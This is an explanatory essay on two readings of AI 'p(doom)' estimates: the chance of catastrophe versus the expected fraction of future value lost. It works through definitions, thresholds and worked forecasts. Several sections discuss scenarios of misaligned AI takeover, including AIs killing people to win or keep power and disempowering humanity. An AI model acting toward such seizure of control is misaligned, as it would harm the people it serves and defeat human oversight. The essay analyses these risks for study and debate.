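# Probability of catastrophe and expected fraction of future value lost: two readings of AI "doom" estimates

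## What a "doom" estimate is meant to measure

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability someone assigns to a disastrous outcome from artificial intelligence. AI researchers and company executives quote it as a percentage, often without saying which outcome they mean. Some people use it for the chance of a catastrophe. Others use it for the share of the future's value they expect humanity to lose, which can be large even if no catastrophe happens.

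Two forecasters who agree about everything can still report very different values of p(doom). Suppose Ines and Karl both see a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity and a 90% chance that humanity survives, in which case they expect a future half as good as the best one it could have had. Ines reports 10%, the chance of the catastrophe. Karl reports 55%, because a 90% chance of half the value is worth 45% of the value, and he counts the missing 55% as doom. If they appeared on a panel together, the audience would take Karl for a pessimist and Ines for something close to an optimist. The two may well end up arguing about how hard it is to make AI safe, even though they agree about that.

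Ines is using the binary reading, in which doom either happens or doesn't, and her figure is the probability that it happens. Karl is using the graded reading, which treats doom as a quantity, so his figure is the fraction of the future's value that he expects humanity to lose.

Two simpler cases show when the readings differ and when they agree. Suppose the future is certain to keep exactly half of its potential. On a strict binary reading, where only a near-total loss counts, the chance of doom is 0%, though someone who counts losing half as a catastrophe would have to say 100%. On the graded reading, the figure is 50%. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the future keeps all of its potential or none. The chance of catastrophe and the expected loss are both 50%, so Ines and Karl report the same number.

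Each reading omits some information. Karl's figure is the same for the certain loss of half the future's potential and for the coin toss, even though everybody is safe in the first case and has an even chance of dying in the second. Ines's figure distinguishes those two cases, but it is 0% whether the future is certain to keep half its potential or all of it.

### From a forum comment to the evening news

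The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and suggested that frightening people was good marketing. The comment was about prophecies of the end of the world in general, including the Doomsday Clock. For more than a decade, the term remained shorthand among the forum's readers and some AI researchers.

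That changed in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the risks. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies between then and September 2026. The last, which reached by far the most people, was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The news site Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), reported that his post had drawn over 110 million views. A very similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly backed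 Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

Lichtenberg doubts that the argument had improved. Americans had turned against data centres earlier that year, so the warning reached people who already disliked the industry. A claim can also seem more plausible simply because people hear it often, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. Cascades amplify true and false warnings alike, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

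The definition of p(doom) presented to the public has varied. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined it as the probability that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, destroys humanity. By September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) used a broader definition, a best guess at the probability of "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario", and noted that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Both definitions treat doom as something that either happens or doesn't. Readers who know p(doom) only from such coverage have no reason to read a figure like Karl's 55% as anything other than the chance of disaster.

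Even the binary reading is ambiguous. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) argued that people who work on reducing the risk should drop the term, partly because it covers so many different probabilities. It might mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It might also mean the conditional probability that we die shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work), or shortly after somebody builds superintelligence. The same person could give these four probabilities very different values. All four concern people dying, so whether doom is an event or a quantity is a further ambiguity, beyond the ones King described.

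On either reading, a doom estimate reflects somebody's state of knowledge, since there is no record of past civilisations that built superintelligence from which to count the failures. In an interview that Axios quotes, Hinton said that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) had already defended subjective estimates in *Existential Risks*, using the first atomic bomb test as an example. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics turned out to rule this out, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk that was present, because people could not exclude it given what they knew then, and people can only act on what they know. Axios adds that inside an AI company a figure of 10% can express enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as it would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety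 giving those odds before take-off.

### Extinction, takeover, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Four outcomes commonly go by the name of doom, and any of them can occur without at least one of the others.

The simplest meaning of "doom" is extinction, in which no people are left. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) qualifies this definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry must be about a premature end. *Homo sapiens* would also be gone if our descendants slowly evolved into a different species, even though nothing terrible had happened. Greaves therefore refines the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

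AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot take it back. The term doesn't specify whether people survive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguished loss of control from mass death in a statement that Axios reported. He expects that if humanity builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, it will permanently lose control of it, and he describes mass death as a possible consequence, saying that most people "could die".

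Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of most of the future for good. This could result from a takeover or from a long series of small decisions to let AI systems run things. People might be miserable, or they might live in great comfort but have no say in anything that matters.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Unlike the other three terms, this one includes a judgment of how bad an outcome is. The idea goes back to Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 version pairs premature extinction with the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) defines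 an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers Bostrom's and Ord's definitions essentially equivalent. Ord does not list extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as a convenient shorthand for Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life".

Bostrom and Ord both define existential risk to cover much more than extinction. Bostrom sorts these risks into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, Bostrom's term for a far more advanced successor to the present human condition. A "shriek" is an advanced future that achieves only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually changes until the things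 we value vanish, or exist "to only a minuscule degree of what could have been achieved". Ord's three kinds are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia, in which civilisation remains intact but has little or no value.

Ord's dystopia does not require an AI takeover. Greaves describes a human regime that uses advanced technology to rule the whole world permanently, with most people living badly. AI would then have contributed to an existential catastrophe while humans remained in control. Greaves also allows that, from an impartial point of view, an AI takeover need not be a catastrophe even if every human died, provided the AI systems that replaced humanity were themselves intelligent and sentient or created great numbers of other beings with good lives. Many people will object to that view, but it means that an estimate of the chance of takeover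 can be higher or lower than an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, so one cannot be substituted for the other.

Whimpers are hard to fit into the binary reading. A whimper may have no identifiable moment at which it happened, and it counts as a catastrophe only because the shortfall is so large. A civilisation that drifted in the same way but achieved a third of what it could have has also lost a great deal, and it is unclear under Bostrom's wording whether that loss is drastic enough to count.

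### Putting a future on a scale from 0 to 1

These definitions depend on what "potential" means, and a sensible measure of it has to account for how likely good futures are. Greaves uses an example to reject one natural definition, the value of the best future that remains possible. In the example, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and its technology leaves only about a 1% chance that anyone overthrows it before humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, so on this definition humanity has lost no potential. But it has surely lost nearly all of it, because good futures are now so unlikely.

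The standard tool is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning £100 has an expected value of £25, although it never pays £25. In the dictatorship example, suppose a free future has a value of 1 and permanent tyranny has a value of 0. Before the takeover, if freedom looked safe, the expected value was close to 1. Afterwards it is 0.01. Karl's calculation works the same way: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This average is not one of the outcomes he thinks possible, which are 0 and 0.5.

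Such averages need numbers, but the value of a future has no natural unit. People who reason this way commonly assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, so "half the value of the future" means 0.5, the value halfway between them. Greaves sets the lower point similarly, by equating the value of humanity's future with whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Futures worse than extinction, such as one of permanent misery, fall below 0.

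Both ends of the scale depend on value judgments. Setting the bottom at extinction makes most sense for people who think an early end to humanity would be enormously bad, and Greaves acknowledges that not everyone does. On some moral theories, what matters is how things go for people who exist, and the absence of people who never will exist is little or no loss. Other theories give so much weight to preventing suffering that an empty future may not count as bad. Greaves thinks people with such views would still have a use for the idea of existential catastrophe, since they too would dread a permanent global tyranny, but they would need a different way to measure it.

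The top of the scale depends on how good a future could get, which depends partly on the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. This endowment is finite because the expansion of the universe puts the most distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but it is vastly larger than what is available on Earth. Greaves observes that humans are the only species on the planet with a remotely realistic prospect of settling any of it.

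Suppose AI systems take the rest of the universe and leave humanity the Earth, where people live happily for as long as the planet is habitable. If the best feasible future would have filled other galaxies with good lives, and value is proportional to the number of such lives, Karl would report a loss of nearly 100%. Ines would report 0% if she defines catastrophe as extinction. A third forecaster, who thinks humanity living happily on Earth has most of the value the future could hold, could use Karl's method and get a figure close to Ines's.

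## Doom as an event: how much loss counts as a catastrophe

On the binary reading, p(doom) is the probability that the future loses more than some fraction t of its value. Let L be the fraction lost, where L is 0 if the future goes as well as it feasibly could and 1 if humanity goes extinct tomorrow. Then p(doom) is P(L > t). Anyone who reports a single percentage must assume a value of t, usually without stating it.

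The standard definitions leave t open. Bostrom (2002) wrote that an existential catastrophe must "drastically" curtail humanity's potential, but he gave examples only at the two ends of the range. In what he calls a whimper, the things we value survive to a "minuscule" degree at most. A civilisation that dies out because it has used up every resource within its reach does not count as a catastrophe, since it could have achieved "a good part of its potential" first. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reclassified the risks as extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In a flawed realisation, a technologically mature civilisation achieves "but a small part" of the value it could have had. If it achieves "a reasonably large part" before the universe runs down, he counts that as a success. He does not say in either paper where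 a small part ends and a reasonably large part begins.

The size of the loss also depends on what one values. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that if a desirable future must include the people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a "shriek", because almost all of them would have died by then. He did not try to settle whether a desirable future must include them.

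Others have since put numbers on the threshold. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and she accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague. The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set a much stricter threshold in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a companion to a series of essays on improving the long-run future. They call an outcome "near zero" if its value lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100% is a future so good that you see only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a better one. That amounts to losing at least 99.9%. One commenter on LessWrong counts only losses above roughly 99.999%, arguing that a civilisation that achieved only 1% of what was possible could still be unbelievably good by present standards.

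Suppose Lena assigns a 10% chance to the future losing all its value, 15% to it losing 99.95%, 20% to it losing 95%, 25% to it losing 60% and 30% to it losing 20%. Her p(doom) depends on whose threshold for doom she adopts.

| Loss that counts as a catastrophe | Who suggests it | Lena's p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Greaves, as an acceptable alternative | 70% |
| More than 90% | Greaves | 45% |
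| More than 99.9% | MacAskill and Trammell | 25% |
| More than 99.999% | A LessWrong commenter | 10% |

Lena's beliefs are the same in every row. (Greaves measures loss against the future people now expect, not the best feasible one, so her percentages would need converting before a strict comparison.)

The threshold would matter much less if middling futures were unlikely. If Lena had expected a 25% chance of losing everything and a 75% chance of losing 5%, all four rows would show 25%. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi quote Bostrom making a similar point. He says the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

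MacAskill and Trammell's test covers futures whose value falls within a band around zero. A future full of astronomical suffering would be far worse than extinction, so it lies outside the band, and they count it as a terrible way of surviving. Under the simple formula, the same future has an L greater than 1 and counts as doom at all four thresholds. A forecaster who uses MacAskill and Trammell's cut-off therefore has to decide separately how to treat futures with negative value.

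### From extinction to expected value

The formula also doesn't specify what kind of loss L measures. It could be the value that the future actually lacks, or the value that people should expect it to lack after some event. Greaves prefers expected value, after considering several definitions that don't quite work.

Greaves begins with the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth. This definition is fairly clear, but it leaves out disasters that would be about as bad. A nuclear war or a pandemic might kill most people and leave the rest at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever arising again. Climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction any more likely. She therefore looks for a definition that covers extinction and any event nearly as bad.

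One obvious definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. If this means value actually lost, nobody could be sure at the time whether a catastrophe had happened. After a dictator seized the world, people would have to wait and see whether the regime fell. Greaves accepts this implication. More strangely, the definition can also make trivial acts catastrophes. Helping someone across the road would be an existential catastrophe if the delay affected which people met and which children they had, and a permanent world dictatorship arose a century later as a result.

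One possible solution is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths were in the Boxing Day tsunami. But most of the harm in an existential catastrophe comes later, in centuries that go badly or never happen, so this would exclude the cases the definition is meant to cover. Another is to count only harm that people could have predicted. This gives the right answer about crossing the road, but a predictable loss of value is close to a loss of expected value, and Greaves thinks it more natural to use expected value directly.

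In her version, an event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of the future by more than a fraction t of what immediate, painless extinction would take away:

EV(before) − EV(given the event) > t × [EV(before) − EV(given extinction)]

In the dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow, the takeover lowers expected value from about 1 to 0.01. This is 99% of the loss from extinction, so the takeover is a catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds. It remains one even if rebels later overthrow the regime. Their victory would be a separate event that enormously increases expected value, and Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt have proposed calling such an event an "existential eucatastrophe". If L measured the value actually lost, the takeover would have a 99% probability of being a catastrophe, and it would turn out never to have been one if a revolt succeeded.

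If the chance of overthrow is q, the takeover loses a fraction 1 − q of the expected value. It stops counting as a catastrophe once q reaches 10% under a 90% threshold, or 0.1% under a 99.9% threshold. Greaves's dictatorship would therefore no longer qualify under the 99.9% threshold. MacAskill and Trammell instead ask whether something has happened to "essentially guarantee" a future of near-zero value, and it is debatable whether odds of 99% amount to a guarantee.

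These choices can change a forecast a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives such a takeover a 20% chance and thinks rebels would then have a 40% chance of ending it. If doom means value actually lost, her p(doom) is 12%, the chance that the takeover happens and lasts. If doom means a loss of expected value, the takeover reduces expected value by 60%, so her p(doom) is 20% with a 50% threshold and zero with a 90% threshold.

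A further difficulty is that expected value depends on what people know. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself permanent and has kept this secret. Suppose the resistance gives itself a 90% chance of winning until somebody discovers the truth. The discovery lowers the expected value of the future from 0.9 to 0, so it looks like a catastrophe, although the takeover had already caused the loss. Greaves proposes asking what the discovery would change rather than what it would reveal. Learning that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the calculation should leave the odds of permanence unchanged. Under this method, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging, the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe but not a catastrophe itself.

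Bostrom and Ord write about lost potential, and Greaves argues that potential is just expected value. If it meant the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship would not count as a loss of potential. Even extinction might not, since there is always some chance that a quantum fluctuation restores humanity down to the last atom. That chance is too small to reassure anyone, but once the size of the chances matters, the natural measure is expected value.

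Ord also considered defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course open to it. Greaves objects that this definition leaves out many of the scenarios people worry about, because what makes them worrying is that humanity would not follow anything like the best course.

Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. She imagines a sadist who, this century, creates more tortured people than the total who would otherwise live after 2200. The sadist then dies, and life returns to normal. This could lower expected value as much as extinction would, but she thinks it reasonable to exclude it because it is very different from the disasters people have in mind, which lower the value of the whole future.

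### Leaving humanity the Solar System

Suppose AIs take the reachable universe for their own purposes but leave humanity a comfortable life in the Solar System. Whether this is doom depends much less on the threshold t than on whether value grows in proportion to the amount of good life. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length, or about 10¹⁸ years of life, and that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years. If value does grow in proportion, a humanity that stayed on Earth would keep one part in 10¹⁶ of it. Even if the rest of the Solar System held a billion times as many people as the Earth, the loss would be about 99.99999%, which is above the strictest threshold in Lena's table. Someone who doesn't think value grows in this way may see hardly any loss.

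Using an absolute threshold can change which futures count as catastrophes. The LessWrong commenter who uses 99.999% also suggested an absolute test, under which a future counts as a catastrophe if it contains no more value than a thousand times the happiest billion human lives of 2024, or a trillion very happy lives. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives on Earth would have ten thousand times that value if they were equally happy, so the Solar System case would not count as a catastrophe.

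In July 2025, a LessWrong contributor used the case of AIs permanently taking almost everything beyond humanity's reach to show how much doom and existential catastrophe can differ. About four billion galaxies are within reach of the Solar System. Permanently losing nearly all of them would be a drastic loss of potential, and so an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Yet many people would not call it doom, since everyone might live. Someone can therefore quote a low p(doom) and still think AIs will very likely take almost everything. The contributor suspected that some people defend the modest claim that doom is unlikely while their listeners hear the stronger claim that humanity's future is fairly safe. The same ambiguity affects people who quote a very high p(doom) but think extinction considerably less likely. The contributor advised dropping the word "doom" and stating one's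 view on permanent disempowerment.

Some readers objected that an "existential" catastrophe should be one in which humanity ceases to exist. A war is existential for a country if it threatens to destroy it, and a politician who used the word for a war that merely limited future growth would seem dishonest. Greaves has some sympathy with complaints of this kind, but she thinks they show at most that the wider concept needs a different name. The word "extinction" is already available for talking only about everyone dying.

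Others objected that people judge a future against what they have now. Nobody has other galaxies now, so failing to get them is hardly comparable to the violent death of everyone alive. The contributor replied that humanity is the only intelligent claimant we know of and could work its way towards those galaxies, so they are part of what it stands to lose. This reply seems too quick, because humanity might never settle other galaxies even without AI. Another disaster could come first, debris in orbit could block the way off Earth, or people could decide that the journey wasn't worth making. It would be odd to call a thriving civilisation doomed because it chose not to go. This objection to the reply is less convincing when people want to leave and AIs prevent them.

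This disagreement affects what forecasters can honestly tell the public. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, one participant argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls the cosmos. The participant said it is therefore deceptive to tell people they will almost certainly die if the speaker believes they will probably survive with a tiny share of the universe. Soares agreed that nobody should say "die" when they mean that humanity will be stuck in the Solar System with primitive technology, but said that he did mean death and thinks the Solar System outcome is unlikely.

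A third group of replies concerned what the AIs would do with everything else. AIs built on Earth are also "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves allows that a takeover need not be a catastrophe if they go on to fill the galaxies with good lives. One reader thought this likely, arguing that AIs that bothered to leave humans a solar system must share some human values and would probably do broadly good things elsewhere. That inference is weak if the AIs would give up almost nothing by sparing humans, because even a very slight concern for people would then be enough for them to do it. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi count it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas but otherwise creates a future of almost no value.

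MacAskill and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but decided against it. They find the line between control and its absence very blurry, and they think a future that humans don't control could still have substantial value. They admit that their own test also has an awkward result, since it counts some AI takeovers as survival. If value is proportional to resources, the Solar System case is a catastrophe on their test when the AIs do nothing worthwhile with the other galaxies, but humanity's future has "survived" if the AIs achieve even half a percent of what was possible there.

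### How cheaply an AI could spare people

The Solar System case is more than a thought experiment if people could survive an AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt argues that a takeover is far from certain to kill everyone in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He expects that everyone would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, cared nothing for people and had no outside reason to spare them. The deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial expansion, in which the AIs might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials.

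Keeping people alive would slow this expansion, but probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The delay would matter to the AIs mainly because they would reach the rest of the universe slightly later. Greenblatt estimates that they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Preserving the Earth's environment would mean losing a larger share than keeping people alive in a shelter, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) might mean losing something like a trillionth.

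Christiano gave a similar figure in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year. Human societies readily spend more than that on many minor concerns, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with similarly varied preferences might spare people without caring about them much.

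Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive of this kind. Training might leave them with some slight concern for people, or they might expect aliens who care about humans to reward them. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail to protect people at around 20%. An AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, several AIs might be competing too hard to slow down, or an AI busy with other things might never act on the motive. He therefore estimates a chance of around 70% that a small motive exists and is enough to protect people.

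Soares doubts the first step because he thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An AI that cared about something resembling humans might also prefer to build an optimised imitation of them. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, partly because developers who could instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. Christiano responds to this kind of argument by saying that minds acquire their preferences in messy ways, so nobody can be confident that an AI would have no concern at all for the civilisation that made it. The case for human survival therefore depends both on how little sparing people would require and on a guess about the psychology of AIs that nobody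 has built yet.

Even so, Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill many people. After allowing for the chance that the AIs care a good deal about people, he gives industrial expansion a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. The struggle for power could also be deadly, both because failed attempts could kill people and because AIs, especially weak ones, might find it easier to win or stay in power by killing most of the people who could resist them. If expansion doesn't wipe out humanity, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds a small chance, 4% for extinction, that AIs would actively want people dead or would alter them so radically that it amounted to killing them. A slight preference for human survival would do little against either of these last two dangers,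 because the AI would have much more to lose by sparing people.

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die on average, and the chance of extinction is about 25%. Suppose Lena accepts the 25% figure and gives such a takeover a 40% chance. Her probability of extinction by this route is then 10%, which leaves a 30% chance of a takeover in which some people survive but AIs hold effectively all the power. Whether her p(doom) is 10% or 40% depends on whether she counts that outcome as doom.

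## Doom as a quantity: the expected fraction of value lost

Lena's p(doom) could be anything from 10% to 70%, depending on her threshold. She doesn't need a threshold under the graded reading, because it counts every loss in proportion to its size. Instead, she has to decide what to measure the loss against and what counts as losing everything.

Let V be the value of the future on a scale where extinction is 0, and let B be the value of the benchmark, the future against which she measures the loss. The fraction lost is

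L = 1 − V/B

and the graded figure is the expected value of this fraction, E[L]. If the benchmark is the best feasible future, with a value of 1, then L is simply 1 − V.

Suppose a forecaster called Tomas thinks one of four futures will happen.

| Future | Probability | Value | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 100% | 10.00% |
| Survival with almost nothing of value | 15% | 0.01 | 99% | 14.85% |
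| Mediocre survival | 45% | 0.3 | 70% | 31.50% |
| Good survival | 30% | 0.8 | 20% | 6.00% |
| Total | 100% | | | 62.35% |

Tomas gives a 10% chance to extinction, 25% to losing more than 90% of future value, and 70% to losing more than half. His expected loss is 62%. Extinction contributes only 10 of those 62 percentage points. About half of the 62 come from the mediocre future, which doesn't count as doom if the threshold is a 90% loss.

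The graded figure can be lower than the binary one. With a threshold of 50%, Tomas's binary figure is 70%, which is above his expected loss, because the mediocre future counts as fully doomed on the binary reading but only 70% doomed on the graded one. As long as no future beats the benchmark, the expected loss is at least the probability of extinction, but it can be lower than the probability of a more loosely defined catastrophe.

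### What it means for a future to be worth 0.3

Tomas can't average these values unless a number like 0.3 has a definite meaning. MacAskill (2025) defines such numbers using gambles in *Better Futures*, a collection written partly with Fin Moorhouse. A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

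A graded estimate is therefore a stronger commitment than it may seem. Tomas has to believe that a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of mediocre survival. That mediocre future might delight nearly everybody alive today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their scale implies this, and they don't find it intuitively obvious that most good futures fall so far short. They add that someone could agree that the gamble has better prospects and still think it very wrong to take, because it would impose an enormous risk on other people.

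The method also assumes that a person can compare any two futures, and that their comparisons between gambles are consistent in the ways standard expected utility theory requires. Some reasonable moral views don't meet these conditions. For example, someone might think that a small civilisation of great artists is neither better nor worse than a huge civilisation of contented people, and not equally good either. That person can still estimate the chance of extinction, but may be unable to estimate the expected fraction of value lost.

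### The average of every binary figure

An exact formula connects the two readings. If L always lies between 0 and 1, then

E[L] = ∫₀¹ P(L > t) dt

In words, the expected loss is the average of the binary figures at every threshold t from 0 to 1.

To see why, take the mediocre future, which loses 70%, and raise the threshold from 0 to 1. The future counts as a catastrophe until the threshold reaches 0.7, so it counts at 70% of the thresholds. Likewise, a future that loses 20% counts at 20% of them. If we average over thresholds for each future and then over the futures, weighting each by its probability, we get the expected loss. We get the same result if we average over the futures first, which gives the binary figure P(L > t) at each threshold, and then use the integral to average those figures.

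We can check this with Tomas's numbers. All four of his futures lose at least 20%, so his binary figure is 100% at any threshold below 0.2. It is 70% for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.7, 25% between 0.7 and 0.99, and 10% from there up to 1. Weighting each figure by the width of its range gives

0.2 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% + 0.29 × 25% + 0.01 × 10% = 62.35%

which matches the table. Tomas's binary figure is above his graded one at every threshold below 0.7 and under it at every threshold from 0.7 upwards. Since most of the thresholds that people have proposed are 90% or more, a forecaster like Tomas will usually sound more pessimistic on the graded reading.

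If we know only one binary figure, we can still set limits on the expected loss. Suppose the chance of losing more than a fraction t is p. Then

t × p ≤ E[L] ≤ p + t × (1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest if catastrophes barely exceed the threshold t and all other futures lose nothing. It is highest if catastrophes destroy everything and all other futures lose exactly t. These limits are usually far apart. For example, a 20% chance of losing more than 90% of the value is compatible with an expected loss anywhere from 18% to 92%. Two forecasters could therefore both report a p(doom) of 20% even if, assuming no catastrophe, one expects an almost perfect future and the other expects losses just below the threshold.

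A second threshold narrows the range of possible expected losses. If Tomas told us only that he sees a 25% chance of losing more than 90% of future value, his expected loss could be anywhere from 22.5% to 92.5%. If he added that he sees a 70% chance of losing more than half, it would be between 45% and 80.5%.

The expected fraction of value lost also doesn't determine the probability of catastrophe. If the expected loss is 62%, the chance of losing more than 90% of future value could be anywhere from zero to about 69%. It would be zero if the future were certain to lose exactly 62% of its value.

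The lower limit on expected loss helps readers interpret reassuring estimates. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025), by the LessWrong contributor who advised dropping the word "doom", gives the example of a p(doom) of 20% alongside a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. If an existential catastrophe means losing more than 90% of future value, these estimates imply an expected loss of at least 81%.

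### When the two readings agree

The gap between extinction risk and expected loss comes from the futures in which humanity survives. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement that proposed the 99.9% threshold, MacAskill and Trammell approximate the expected value of the future as S × F. Here S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The expected loss is then 1 − SF, which we can write as

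E[L] = (1 − S) + S × (1 − F)

The term 1 − S is the binary figure, and S × (1 − F) is the value lost in surviving futures. Tomas's S is 90%, because even a future worth 0.01 is above MacAskill and Trammell's cut-off for near-zero value. His F is about 0.42, so the two terms come to 10% and 52%.

If surviving futures achieve everything they could, F is 1 and the gap between the two readings disappears. The readings also nearly agree if every likely future has a value close to 0 or close to 1, because the exact threshold for catastrophe then hardly matters. If every future loses either less than 5% or more than 95% of its value, the two figures can't differ by more than five percentage points.

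*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this kind of picture Dichotomy, and defines it as the view that the future's value will almost certainly fall in one of two clusters, one near zero and one at some high value, whatever we do. Dichotomy alone doesn't make the two readings agree, because the high cluster also has to be close to the benchmark. The paper mentions that cultural evolution might push all surviving civilisations towards the same, far from ideal, kind of society. Suppose that society would be worth 0.3, and that humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct before reaching it. The futures fall into two clusters, but the chance of losing more than 90% of the value is 10%, while the expected loss is 73%. The best feasible future could still be far above the higher cluster, because on MacAskill and Trammell's definition a one-in-a-thousand chance of something much better would be enough to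 keep it there.

The two figures also differ when someone is unsure whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose Tomas gives equal weight to his four-outcome forecast and to a dichotomous one that gives a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of the best feasible future. His probability of extinction stays at 10%, but his expected loss is halfway between 10% and 62%, or about 36%. MacAskill and Assadi argue on similar grounds that people who are unsure whether the future is dichotomous should generally act as if it isn't. But they note that if the best futures would be vastly better in a dichotomous world than in any other, that possibility could dominate the average, and the overall distribution could be close to dichotomous.

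### Choosing a benchmark

It might seem natural to measure loss against the future that people now expect, as Greaves does. But the graded reading can't use this benchmark, because the average loss would always be zero:

E[1 − V/E[V]] = 1 − E[V]/E[V] = 0

Tomas now expects a value of 0.3765. Compared with that, mediocre survival is a loss of about 20% and good survival is a gain of 112%, but the gains and losses cancel exactly when he averages over all four futures. They would cancel for any forecaster who expects the future to be better than extinction, so a graded p(doom) needs a benchmark above the value that people currently expect. Greaves doesn't have this problem, because she uses the benchmark to judge particular events and doesn't average over everything that might happen.

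MacAskill and Trammell measure loss against the best feasible future. Futures that beat their 1-in-10,000 standard count as negative losses, but they are so unlikely that they hardly affect the average loss unless some are hundreds or thousands of times better than the standard.

A more practical difficulty is that the benchmark can change. Suppose a forecaster thinks the best feasible future is worth 100 units and expects the actual future to be worth 40, so her expected loss is 60%. She then learns that most of the galaxies she was counting on are out of reach, and lowers her estimates to 50 units for the best feasible future and 35 for the actual one. Her prospects are worse, but her expected loss has fallen to 30%. MacAskill and Trammell deal with this by keeping the original benchmark when they compare estimates. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that anything that improved every possible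 future could also raise the benchmark. To prevent this, they fix the benchmark using the probabilities of an observer who is much better informed than we are, though still unable to predict chaotic events. Nobody knows those probabilities, so anyone who quotes a percentage has to guess the value of the benchmark as well as the value of the future.

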